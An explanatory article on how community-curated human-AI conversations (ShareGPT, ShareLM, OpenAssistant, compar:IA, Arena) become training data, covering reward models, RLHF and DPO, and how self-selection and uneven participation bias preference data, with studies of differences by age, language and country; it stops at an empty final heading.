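# Community curation of human-AI dialogue as training data: self-selection, feedback loops and the amplification of curators' preferences

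## How people's choices among AI conversations become training data

In community curation of human-AI dialogue, volunteers and ordinary users write, share, rate or rank conversations, and so help decide what developers use to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers then train it to answer people, a stage called post-training. This stage needs examples of good replies, or judgments about which of several replies is better, and some of these come from people outside the companies.

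A curator is anyone whose writing, sharing, rating or ranking of AI conversations helps decide what a model learns from. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, divide the people around a model into data workers, developers, end users and those whom the model affects indirectly. A curator is usually an end user who does part of a data worker's job, sometimes without knowing it. Curators include people who install a browser plugin to donate their chats and people who click a thumbs-up icon once.

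Companies also choose and hire annotators to write and rank replies, and use the results in the same training methods. Curators, however, mostly decide for themselves whether to take part and how much (self-selection), so they may differ from the much larger public that will use the model.

People curate AI conversations in four ways: they share or donate whole chats, write and rank replies as volunteers, vote between two anonymous models, or rate replies inside a chat product. These methods differ considerably in what they record and who can use the data.

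### Sharing and donating chats

ShareGPT, a free browser extension from late 2022, turned a ChatGPT conversation into a permanent web link with one click. According to its *Privacy Policy*, it collected the conversations, and some users' avatar images, so that they could be shared. Its Chrome Web Store listing, *ShareGPT*, shows 40,000 users and invites people to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations". Other people decided to use the conversations as training data. The site had an interface that let programs fetch conversations in bulk, and before it closed someone scraped about 90,000 of them, mostly in English and other Western languages according to the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*. Anyone who accepts the conditions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, can still download them.

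Collective Cognition, a non-profit website, let people post, tag and vote on ChatGPT conversations. It publicly released only three datasets, each with 156 to 200 rows.

ShareLM is a more deliberate attempt to collect donated chats. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser plugin that records a person's chats on several sites, including ChatGPT and demos of open models. It stores the text, the time, the web address (which identifies the model) and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down, under a random user ID. Donors may add their age, country and gender. The chats stay on the donor's computer for 24 hours, during which the donor can rate or delete them. They then go to a server that removes names, addresses and phone numbers before public release. Deleting a chat after release has little effect, since others will probably have copies.

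Users of these tools choose what to share at different points. ShareGPT users clicked a button for each conversation, so the data contain chats that somebody thought worth showing. ShareLM records every conversation on a supported site by default, so users mostly choose once, when they install the plugin, although they can later pause it or delete conversations. ShareGPT therefore probably over-represents striking conversations, while ShareLM over-represents the topics that people who install such plugins tend to discuss.

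Of the three, only ShareLM shows any activity in 2026, and only a little. According to ShareGPT's notice, which the code index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, maintenance had stopped as of 2024 and bulk access is gone. Collective Cognition has released no data since October 2023, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues list it as inactive. The ShareLM plugin has a version dated 23 March 2026, when Chromeboard's *Sharelm Share Your Chat C* page listed 44 users; on 6 June, ExtScope's *ShareLM* page listed 35. The wider ShareLM collection has over 2.3 million conversations because its creators merged the plugin's chats with existing datasets, two of them very large.

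Share buttons in chat products have largely replaced these tools. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations by searching the Internet Archive for the links that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude create when a user shares a chat, and they are still collecting more. The *sharetrawl* dataset combines the ShareChat conversations with others from the open web. Access is for non-commercial research, and the maintainers approve each request by hand. Few of the people in these datasets meant to donate their conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes another scrape of public links, which included what appeared to be the texts of non-disclosure agreements.

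*WildChat* gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to collect their transcripts. Its users did not pick out individual conversations to show to others, so it offers a useful comparison with chats published through share links. Yan and colleagues report that share-link conversations average 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in WildChat, and that OpenAI's moderation filter flags 2.9% of their user turns as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. People may prefer to publish longer, more polite chats, but these figures are not enough to establish that. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses both corpora, cautions that they differ in other ways besides collection method, such as model version.

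### Writing, voting and rating

Volunteers who write and rank text do the most work per contribution. In OpenAssistant, the main project of this kind, volunteers wrote both the user's prompts and the assistant's replies, and ranked competing replies. The resulting text and rankings are available for public use. The project closed in October 2023, after other teams had trained on its data, as Willison noted in *OpenAssistant is Completed*.

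Voting requires much less of people. One example is compar:IA, a site that the French government opened in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *compar:IA*. A visitor ticks a box consenting to reuse of the data and types any prompt, without creating an account. Two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to single messages, or vote for one side overall. The site then reveals which models they were and estimates the energy each used. Arena, the longer-running site whose code compar:IA first adapted, also collects votes between anonymous models. It shares de-identified conversations in public datasets and with the companies that make the models.

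By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and more than 250,000 votes. It keeps prompts, replies, votes and reactions, but no names or identifiers beyond short-term session IDs. This protects voters, but it also means nobody can tell from the data alone who they were or how many votes one person cast over the months. Before publication, another language model screens every conversation for personal information, and the site drops any conversation that contains it, about 5% of the total. Users give no opinion on many turns. A July 2026 release, which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses, has 641,277 turns and roughly 208,000 human reactions, about one for every three turns.

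The French government publishes the data under an open licence, but replies from proprietary models, and from some models whose parameters are public, may be used for analysis and evaluation but not for training. Even so, when Termignon and colleagues surveyed people who had requested access, 32% of the 25 who answered were using the data to train models. The small survey does not show which models' replies they used.

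Chat companies collect ratings from people using their products for their own purposes, which no public site can quite reproduce, but outsiders do not ordinarily see this data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also stores the whole related conversation when a user rates a reply. It keeps this data for up to five years and undertakes to de-link the feedback from the user's ID before using it, according to one of its privacy pages.

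### The routes into a model

The simplest way to use selected conversations is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing model to imitate them. At each point in the assistant's reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the word in the chosen reply more likely. This procedure doesn't compare replies with one another, so curators influence the model only by choosing which ones to include.

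The standard example is *Vicuna*, a 2023 chatbot that the research group LMSYS made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. Other models have used far fewer. The developer of *Collective Cognition v1* trained it on 100 shared GPT-4 chats in three minutes on one graphics card, and reported that it competed with models ten times its size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One benchmark is weak evidence of quality, but the size of the dataset gives an idea of how few people's chats can go into a public model.

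Votes need an extra step, because a list of wins and losses does not yet give training a number to raise. The usual device is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each competitor a score *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Solving for the score difference gives s_A − s_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At 75% it is about 1.10, and at 50% it is zero. Predictions depend only on these differences, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. The formula can also predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1) and the formula predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time, though real preferences may not follow this pattern.

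compar:IA uses the formula to rank whole models, with one score for each. For training, developers want a score for each reply, including replies that no person has seen, and so they build a reward model: a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. They feed it pairs in which a curator picked one reply, and adjust it until the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to its outputs, gives the curators' actual picks as high a probability as possible. Where voters split 60 to 40 over a pair, the best-fitting gap is 0.41. A wider gap would fit the majority's votes better, but it would fit the minority's so much worse that the overall fit would decline.

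Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, over many rounds. Left alone, this process can wander into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the strength of this KL penalty. A small β lets training move the chatbot further in pursuit of reward.

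Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. Instead, it scores each reply by how much its probability has changed since training began. The score is β × ln(probability now / probability at the start), which is positive if the chatbot has become more likely to write the reply and negative if it has become less likely. Developers put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the chatbot directly on the voted pairs, which is simpler and takes less computation. Votes like those collected by compar:IA can be used with either method.

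Developers can also use votes without training on them. Suppose a company enters five candidate versions of its next model on a voting site under anonymous labels and releases the one with the highest score. Voters' preferences then determine which version the public gets, even though none of the five was trained on the votes. Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, allows this kind of testing. A company may try several variants before release, Arena gathers at least 1,000 votes on each unless the company withdraws it, and the company receives the results privately. Choosing a release this way also seems to fall outside compar:IA's licence restriction, so voters' preferences can shape the next model even where the licence forbids training. A developer who may not train on a proprietary model's replies may still use them for evaluation, which includes picking a version to release.

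### Accuracy, representativeness and exaggeration

Suppose that on a voting site a long reply with headings beats a short plain one 60% of the time, and a company's next model, trained on those votes, writes long replies with headings to everyone. Critics might blame careless voters, unrepresentative voters, or the training. These are separate complaints, but evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

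A single vote is accurate if the person meant to click that side, read both replies, and noticed errors such as a wrong date. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) distinguishes annotation errors, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from legitimate disagreement, which it calls human label variation. It cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases came from pure error. If that holds more widely, most of the 40% who preferred the short reply made no mistake and just wanted something different from a reply.

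Representativeness concerns who voted, so even careful, sincere votes may come from an unrepresentative group. On compar:IA, the two largest prompt categories, science and education, make up 32% of the total, which Termignon and colleagues think may reflect heavy use in schools. They expected more than 1.5 million students to arrive in 2026 through a national digital-skills platform. They also note that voters receive no pay, rankings or badges, and take this as a sign that the data reflect spontaneous engagement. This is a fair point about motive, and such engagement may well improve accuracy, but it does not show that the voters resemble French speakers in general. Termignon and colleagues themselves list self-selection among the limits of their ranking. A million more votes from the same classrooms would not solve the problem, because they would only measure those students' preferences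 more precisely.

Training can exaggerate a preference even when the votes measure it correctly. Suppose careful voters perfectly represent the model's future users and split 60 to 40 in favour of the long reply. A developer could build a model that writes the long reply about 60% of the time, or one that predicts which reply each user prefers. But a model that simply maximises its score will write the long reply almost every time, because that reply scores 0.41 higher. Four in ten users then get the reply they like less.

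A clearer interface or a fact-checking step can improve accuracy. Recruiting different people, or giving more weight to the votes of groups that rarely take part, can improve representativeness. Correcting exaggeration means changing the training itself, for instance by using a larger β or a different objective. A developer who mistakes the 40% for noise will probably collect more votes on each pair and keep the majority's choice, which removes the minority's choices from the data before training begins.

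## Who takes part, and how much each person counts

To contribute a vote, a volunteer has to hear of a project, join it, keep taking part, think of something to ask, and record an opinion. In a chat product, the user must also allow the company to train on the conversation. Some people drop out at each step, and they may have different preferences from those who stay.

Many people never take part in a project because they don't use chatbots. In a February 2026 survey of US adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 67% of those who never use chatbots thought they were unlikely to start within a year. According to Search Engine Journal's report on the survey, about three-quarters of adults aged 65 and older are non-users, compared with about a third of those under 30. Among non-users, 45% said they did not trust chatbots to give accurate information. These people might well prefer replies that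 admit uncertainty, but they don't vote on them.

Whether the absence of people who don't use chatbots matters depends on whom the model is for. A 70-year-old who has never opened ChatGPT is missing from the data if developers are aiming at the general public, but not if they are aiming at current users.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that closed in 2023, left the fullest public record of who takes part in this kind of curation and how. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) that over 13,500 volunteers completed more than 625,000 small tasks, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. People submitted all but 8,576 of the messages.

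The website split each conversation into single steps. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label a message for quality and spam, or rank several assistant replies to the same message. Volunteers could pick a type of task or have the site assign one at random, weighted toward what the project needed. Since several volunteers could answer the same message, conversations grew into branching trees.

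Who heard of the project depended largely on publicity. English and Spanish dominate the messages. Kilcher and colleagues expected English to be common because the project began among English-speaking open-source developers. They attribute the amount of Spanish to promotion by prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and their acknowledgements thank one of them, the YouTuber Carlos Santana, for promoting the site on a large scale. The mix of languages therefore reflects who advertised the project more than how many people speak each language.

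The site awarded points to keep volunteers contributing. An assistant reply earned more than an opening prompt because it took more work, and the site held back much of the reward until other users had reacted. A reply gained points if others ranked it highly, and lost them if others marked it as spam or voted it down. Daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards ranked users by their points. A separate "Trollboard" for moderators listed the users with the most reports, negative labels and down-votes, so that a few moderators could find the worst behaviour among thousands of contributors.

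These rewards encouraged care but also encouraged people to write what other regulars liked, so the regulars' tastes could shape the replies before anyone trained a model on them. Leaderboards also reward volume, and a small number of "power users" contributed a significant share of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues think this probably over-represents those users' values and interests. They also suspect some people automated their entries. The project banned users who pasted in ChatGPT's answers and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but did not expect to catch every case.

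Volunteers also chose the topics. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the site held a lottery to decide which ones would become conversations. Of the 66,497 trees in the dataset, 52,159 are opening prompts still waiting in that lottery, and only 10,968 are complete. The lottery kept the workload manageable, but because it selected prompts rather than people, someone who submitted fifty prompts had roughly fifty times the chance of setting a topic as someone who submitted one. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that taking subjects from random Wikipedia pages might have reduced this bias.

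Users of compar:IA, the French voting site, leave many turns unrated, even though recording an opinion takes one click. They may react more often when a reply is unusually good or bad. If so, the data would contain little information about ordinary replies.

Most of what is known about the OpenAssistant volunteers themselves comes from an online survey, which the project announced on its Discord chat server and 270 people answered. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues at one point give these figures as describing "the annotators", but the respondents were about 2% of the volunteers, and they selected themselves a second time by answering. Kilcher and colleagues also warn that the survey favours people who were on Discord at the time, and that active contributors were more likely to respond.

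This makes the survey a poor guide to the typical volunteer, though it may be a better guide to the typical message, since active contributors wrote more of them. The favorable results need the same caution, because volunteers who got bored and left in the first week probably never saw the form. Over 95% of respondents were glad to have contributed, and 62% found the tasks enjoyable, although 41% also found them repetitive.

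### Permission to train on chats

People who install ShareLM or vote on compar:IA agree to share their data before they contribute. Companies that run chat products usually assume permission until the user withdraws it. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. In September 2026 this was still the default for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026). Meta's rules differ by country, and people in the EU can object.

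The table compares three products on details that affect who ends up in the data. It draws on OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* and its other help pages, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* with the answers Google updated on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

| Product | Training on personal accounts | What feedback can send after an opt-out | Business accounts |
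|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On until the user switches off "Improve the model for everyone" | The whole rated conversation | Off by default |
| Gemini | Follows the "Keep activity" setting | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Separate terms may apply |
| Claude | Follows a setting that users see at sign-up | The whole rated conversation | Off by default, unless a user sends feedback |

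Before it changed its policy in 2025, Anthropic trained on personal chats only if users had switched this on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the new policy as allowing training unless the user switches it off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up, and after 8 October 2025 they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. A required question probably leads to more deliberate decisions than a switch in a settings menu, even if the default is still to allow training.

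Few people change a default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) measured this for the signal websites use to tell AI companies not to train on their pages. Where a hosting platform sent the signal by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried it; where owners had to switch it on, at most 2.1% did. This evidence comes from website owners, but the same inertia seems likely among chatbot users, where it keeps people in the training data.

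Many users may not know they have a choice about whether chatbots train on their conversations. 9to5Mac reports that in a survey of nearly 2,000 US adults by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy services, 53% did not know or were unsure that most chatbots do this by default. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 14% of the participants who were shown a training opt-out had used one in earlier emotional conversations with a chatbot. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers watched a handful of students make the choice. Four opted out and five kept the default, mostly without giving a reason. One of the five first said "I would opt out of this" but stayed in after reading the description.

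Opting out can also mean losing features. With "Keep activity" off, Gemini can't connect to Google Workspace, so people who want it to search their email have to leave the setting on.

Companies that use chats for training by default probably get a broader sample of personal users than any volunteer project could attract, although privacy-minded people and work done on business accounts are under-represented. This breadth doesn't extend to ratings, because they still come only from people who choose to give them.

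### How participation shifts the result

Self-selection shifts a result by an amount that depends on how strongly participation correlates with the preference being measured. A short derivation gives the exact amount.

For each person *i* in a population, let *y*ᵢ be 1 if they prefer style A and 0 if they don't. Let *r*ᵢ be the number of votes they cast, which may be zero. The population mean of *y* is the share of the public that prefers A. The share of votes for A is

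observed mean = Σ *r*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *r*ᵢ

Dividing the top and bottom by the number of people turns this into mean(*ry*) / mean(*r*). The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so

mean(*ry*) = mean(*r*) × mean(*y*) + Cov(*r*, *y*)

Dividing by mean(*r*) gives

observed mean = population mean + Cov(participation, preference) / mean participation

*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) covers the simpler case in which each person is either in the sample (*r* = 1) or out of it (*r* = 0). Allowing *r* to exceed 1 accounts for people who vote repeatedly.

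The last term is the bias. If frequent voters and non-voters like A equally, the covariance is zero, and so is the bias, however few people vote. If everyone casts twice as many votes, the covariance and the mean participation both double, so the bias stays the same.

Suppose that enthusiasts make up 10% of the public and each casts 45 times as many votes as anyone else. (The numbers are invented.) In a group of ten, if the nine ordinary people cast one vote each, the one enthusiast casts 45, which is five-sixths of the 54 votes. Now suppose that 66% of enthusiasts prefer style A, compared with 30% of the rest.

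- Among the public, support for A is 0.1 × 66% + 0.9 × 30% = 33.6%.
- Among the votes, it is 5/6 × 66% + 1/6 × 30% = 60%.

The formula gives the same answer. Mean participation is 5.4 votes and the covariance is about 1.43, so the gap between A's share of the votes and its share of the public is 1.43 / 5.4, or about 0.264. A gets 60% of the votes although only 33.6% of the public prefers it, even with every vote matching the voter's real preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these votes put A's score 0.41 above its rival's, while a vote of the whole public would put it 0.68 below.

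With these preferences, A wins a majority of votes once enthusiasts cast a little over 11 times as many per head as other people, so the result doesn't depend on a ratio as high as 45. A ratio of 45 could come from a few enthusiasts voting all day, or from 45% of enthusiasts voting once each while only 1% of everyone else does. A limit on votes per person would help only in the first case. Because compar:IA keeps no lasting identifiers, its data cannot show which pattern applies.

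The statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the bias for samples in which each person takes part once or not at all:

bias = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of the preference, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and having the preference. *Six Statistical Senses* (Meng, 2022) applies this to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, where ρ for supporting Trump was about −0.005. Even this small correlation made the answers of 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, no more accurate for estimating Trump's share than those of a simple random sample of about 400 people who all responded truthfully.

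In the invented example, the correlation between votes cast and liking A is about 0.23, far higher than in the election surveys. To measure it on a real voting site, researchers would need to find out what the non-voters prefer.

More data can make a biased sample more misleading, because the stated margin of error shrinks while the bias remains. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a large poll for the 2024 US election, shows that if the response rate and correlation stay fixed, the error relative to the poll's apparent precision grows with the square root of the sample size. If a voting site collected a hundred times as many votes from the same mix of people, it would report a margin of error ten times narrower.

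Some statisticians think this way of judging data is too narrow. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended a very large COVID-19 survey against a critique that used Meng's correlation. They argued that the method measures only how well a survey estimates a single population figure, and that it ignores errors in the answers themselves. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) looks for cases where the same survey could still track changes in vaccination, even if its estimates of the vaccination level were off.

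Both points carry over to votes on chatbots. The formula above ignores errors in the answers, such as misclicks. If a site's crowd and its bias stay constant, its votes can still show whether a new version of a model is more popular than the old one. This helps less with training on the votes, because a reward model learns the level of support rather than the change in it. In the example, it would learn that A is the better style, although most of the public prefers the other one.

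### The case for volunteers

The formula also implies that self-selection does little harm when everyone would agree on the better reply after checking it, as with a sum or a date. Who votes then matters much less than whether they check. Volunteers may be good at this. OpenAssistant asked people who wrote the assistant's replies to do outside research if they needed to, and many found writing these replies the most enjoyable task, though demanding, because of the range of topics. People who choose their own tasks can also stick to what they know. A chemist who picks chemistry questions is probably a better judge of the answers than a random member of the public.

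OpenAssistant also gave volunteers rules intended to keep their own views out of the rankings. It told them to read every reply, put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings. They were not to rank replies by length or "based on personal beliefs". A reply that admitted ignorance was to rank below a correct one but above a wrong one. If volunteers follow such rules, a young programmer and a retired teacher should rank many replies the same way, and the covariance shrinks even though the programmer votes far more often.

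A rule against personal belief helps little when two accurate replies differ only in tone or layout. The guidelines also introduced preferences by asking for friendly, concise replies, and for at least two common viewpoints whenever the assistant had to give an opinion. Kilcher and colleagues found that models trained on the data followed the guidelines very consistently. This suggests that the rules shaped what volunteers wrote, but it is weaker evidence that volunteers set their beliefs aside when ranking.

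Openness is perhaps the strongest argument for OpenAssistant's approach. The project published its data, code and guidelines, described its power users, and ran preliminary political tests on a model trained on the results. It also collected and published the 89.1% figure that critics can cite. Outsiders can filter the messages, count them by language, or train on a different selection.

### What developers disclose about paid annotators

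Paying people removes some kinds of self-selection, because an employer can decide whom to hire and how much work each person does. Whether the result is more representative depends on those decisions, and developers now say very little about them. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six model families from five companies, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and the oldest documents gave the most detailed accounts.

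For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported hiring 40 contractors. About half identified as female, 75% were under 35, 53% lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. OpenAI chose them partly by how well they agreed with its researchers on sensitive content and on rankings. Participation is again related to preference, but here the developer selects the participants.

For an early project, Anthropic hired mainly US-based crowdworkers and picked the most prolific, without filtering for agreement. About 68% were White, and over 70% had a degree. For later models, according to Chalkidis, the company disclosed only that it works with data work platforms and what kinds of tasks their workers do. OpenAI did not describe its annotators in its documents from GPT-4 onwards. Meta described tests for the people who worked on Llama 2, but not how many there were or their demographics.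 Google said that it considered diversity for "certain" data projects on Gemini, but did not make clear whether these included preference data. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen gave no information on hiring or selection.

Chalkidis calls this "labor obfuscation" and suggests several reasons for it besides trade secrecy. Companies have turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and they increasingly use models instead of people to judge replies. Using models as judges would make annotators less important, but outsiders can't tell by how much, since companies often don't disclose in their most recent documents whether they used human preferences at all.

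Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and warn that a narrow or opaque choice of annotators can amplify bias in the resulting model. Most company data would fail that standard simply because the choice of annotators is opaque. Ziems and colleagues add that many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the company. As an exception, they cite Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in five countries.

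## How much preferences differ, and what the offered replies let people express

Self-selection distorts votes only where frequent voters want different things from everyone else, so its effect depends on how much people's preferences differ. Several research teams have measured these differences, usually by paying a broad sample of people to do what volunteers do on voting sites.

### Differences by age, politics and ethnicity

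*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models by 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK. Participants chatted with two models at a time, without seeing their names, on topics they chose themselves. They sent at least three messages, each of which went to both models, then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four qualities such as communication style. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells access to such participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that self-selected voters are a poor substitute for recruited ones. They have published the data, so others can check the results.

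A participant might be 25, Hispanic and a Democrat, and any of these could explain a vote. To separate them, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model. Each AI model gets a general skill score, plus adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The advantage of model A over model B is

η = (skill_A − skill_B) + (adjustments_A − adjustments_B) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments combined on the same scale as a single one. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the ratio e^η : ν : e^−η, where ν is larger for questions that produce more ties. If people over 55 consistently mark a model down, its adjustment for that age group becomes negative and the model falls in that group's ranking. The overall ranking also uses post-stratification to match census figures.

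Preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, also ranked first among older participants in both countries.

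Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, so chance or a slight difference in taste could move one of them several places. Chance probably doesn't explain why age stands out, since Petrova and colleagues collected similar numbers of comparisons from each of the 22 groups they recruited. Some of the age difference might come from topics, because older people may ask about things that Magistral handles less well. Either way, a site that depends on young voters ends up ranking models by how well they serve young people.

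Volunteers are probably younger than the public, so self-selection is likely to favour the models that young people prefer. HUMAINE cannot measure this bias, because its participants had all signed up to do paid tasks online. The older ones are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, so the true difference between generations may be larger than 2.8 places.

Votes also differ by language. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, split Arena votes into four groups by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average but did noticeably worse in some languages. Randomly assigning each user one of four models, with suitable probabilities, served the worst-off group better than giving everyone Gemini. Some of the difference between languages probably comes from how well each model writes them, rather than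 from what their speakers want.

### How the choice of people changes the choice of model

An earlier project, PRISM, covered more of the world with a much smaller sample. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants first described their background and values in a survey. Most then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The 21 models date from 2023, so their ranking is now of little interest, but three case studies on the data show how much such a ranking depends on who takes part.

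In one case study, Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region predicted which topics a person chose. About 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for example, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. Still, people of very different backgrounds often asked almost the same thing. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants, for instance, asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still disagreed about the answers, so topics cannot account for all the differences in preferences.

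In a second case study, which compared rankings, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, Meta's Llama 2 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B gained seven in Africa. These shifts are much larger than HUMAINE's figures, but they are individual examples rather than averages, and the analysis had only 1,246 participants across all regions. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the top ten models were roughly tied. With groups of ten, almost any model could rank highly.

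In the last case study, Kirk and colleagues examined who benefits when a particular group chooses the model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a small group, found the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how much other people liked that model. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 from a sample matched to the US census on age, ethnicity and gender. They also drew groups of 100 only from men, only from white people, and only from people aged 45 or over. They counted one way of drawing the group as better than another if, for every level of satisfaction, it was at least as likely to reach that level.

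- Larger groups from the census-matched sample chose better models for the population than smaller ones.
- Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the US population than mixed groups of 100.
- Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better models for the population as a whole than mixed groups did, but worse ones for people who were not white.

The result for white participants shows why an average can mislead, since a developer who checked only overall satisfaction would have seen no reason to recruit anyone else. Recruiting a large, mixed group didn't please everyone either. When Americans saw the most popular model beside three others chosen at random, they preferred it at most 45% of the time. Chance would give 25%, so the model was clearly popular, but people liked one of the others better more than half of the time.

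This experiment closely resembles a company entering several versions of a model on a voting site and releasing the winner. It is weaker evidence about training on votes, since Kirk and colleagues only chose among existing models. Each national sample had about 300 people, which is too few to represent the country on characteristics the researchers didn't match. The experiment also can't separate people's tastes from the topics they raised, since men, for example, may have chosen models that suited the questions men asked. The UK sample gave similar results, as did a reanalysis that estimated the ratings people would have given to models they never saw.

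### Differences between individual Arena users

People of the same age and country can also disagree. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used a public set of Arena votes to calculate a separate ranking of the models for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times (fewer than 1% of the 13,383 users in the data). They then correlated each personal ranking with the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

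The correlation between individual users' model rankings and the crowd's depended heavily on the rating method. It averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, which are adjusted slightly after every vote, but 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, where it was below 0.1 for 57% of users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users have "fundamentally different model preferences" from the crowd.

The data are too thin to show how much users' preferences differ. Users averaged 59 queries each, spread over 20 models, which comes to about six comparisons per model if each query led to one vote. In PRISM, a group of ten people supplied about 283 comparisons, and even that left the ranking almost arbitrary. Two users with the same tastes would therefore get quite different personal rankings. The Bradley-Terry model is especially unstable with so few votes, because a model that wins all three of its comparisons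 has no finite best-fitting score. Elo starts every model at the same rating and limits each change, which may be why it gave a more sensible result. The significance tests compared the correlations with zero, but it would be more useful to compare them with the correlations that users with identical tastes would produce by chance.

Better evidence comes from an attempt to predict personal rankings from what users asked and how they wrote. If the rankings were pure noise, these features shouldn't predict them. Gârbacea and colleagues trained networks on 97 users and tested them on the other 18. Compared with giving everyone the average ranking, the networks reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. But the researchers also used those 18 users to choose the networks' design, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new users. Individual tastes on Arena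 probably differ in ways that topic and writing style partly predict, but this study can't show by how much.

### Where people mostly agree

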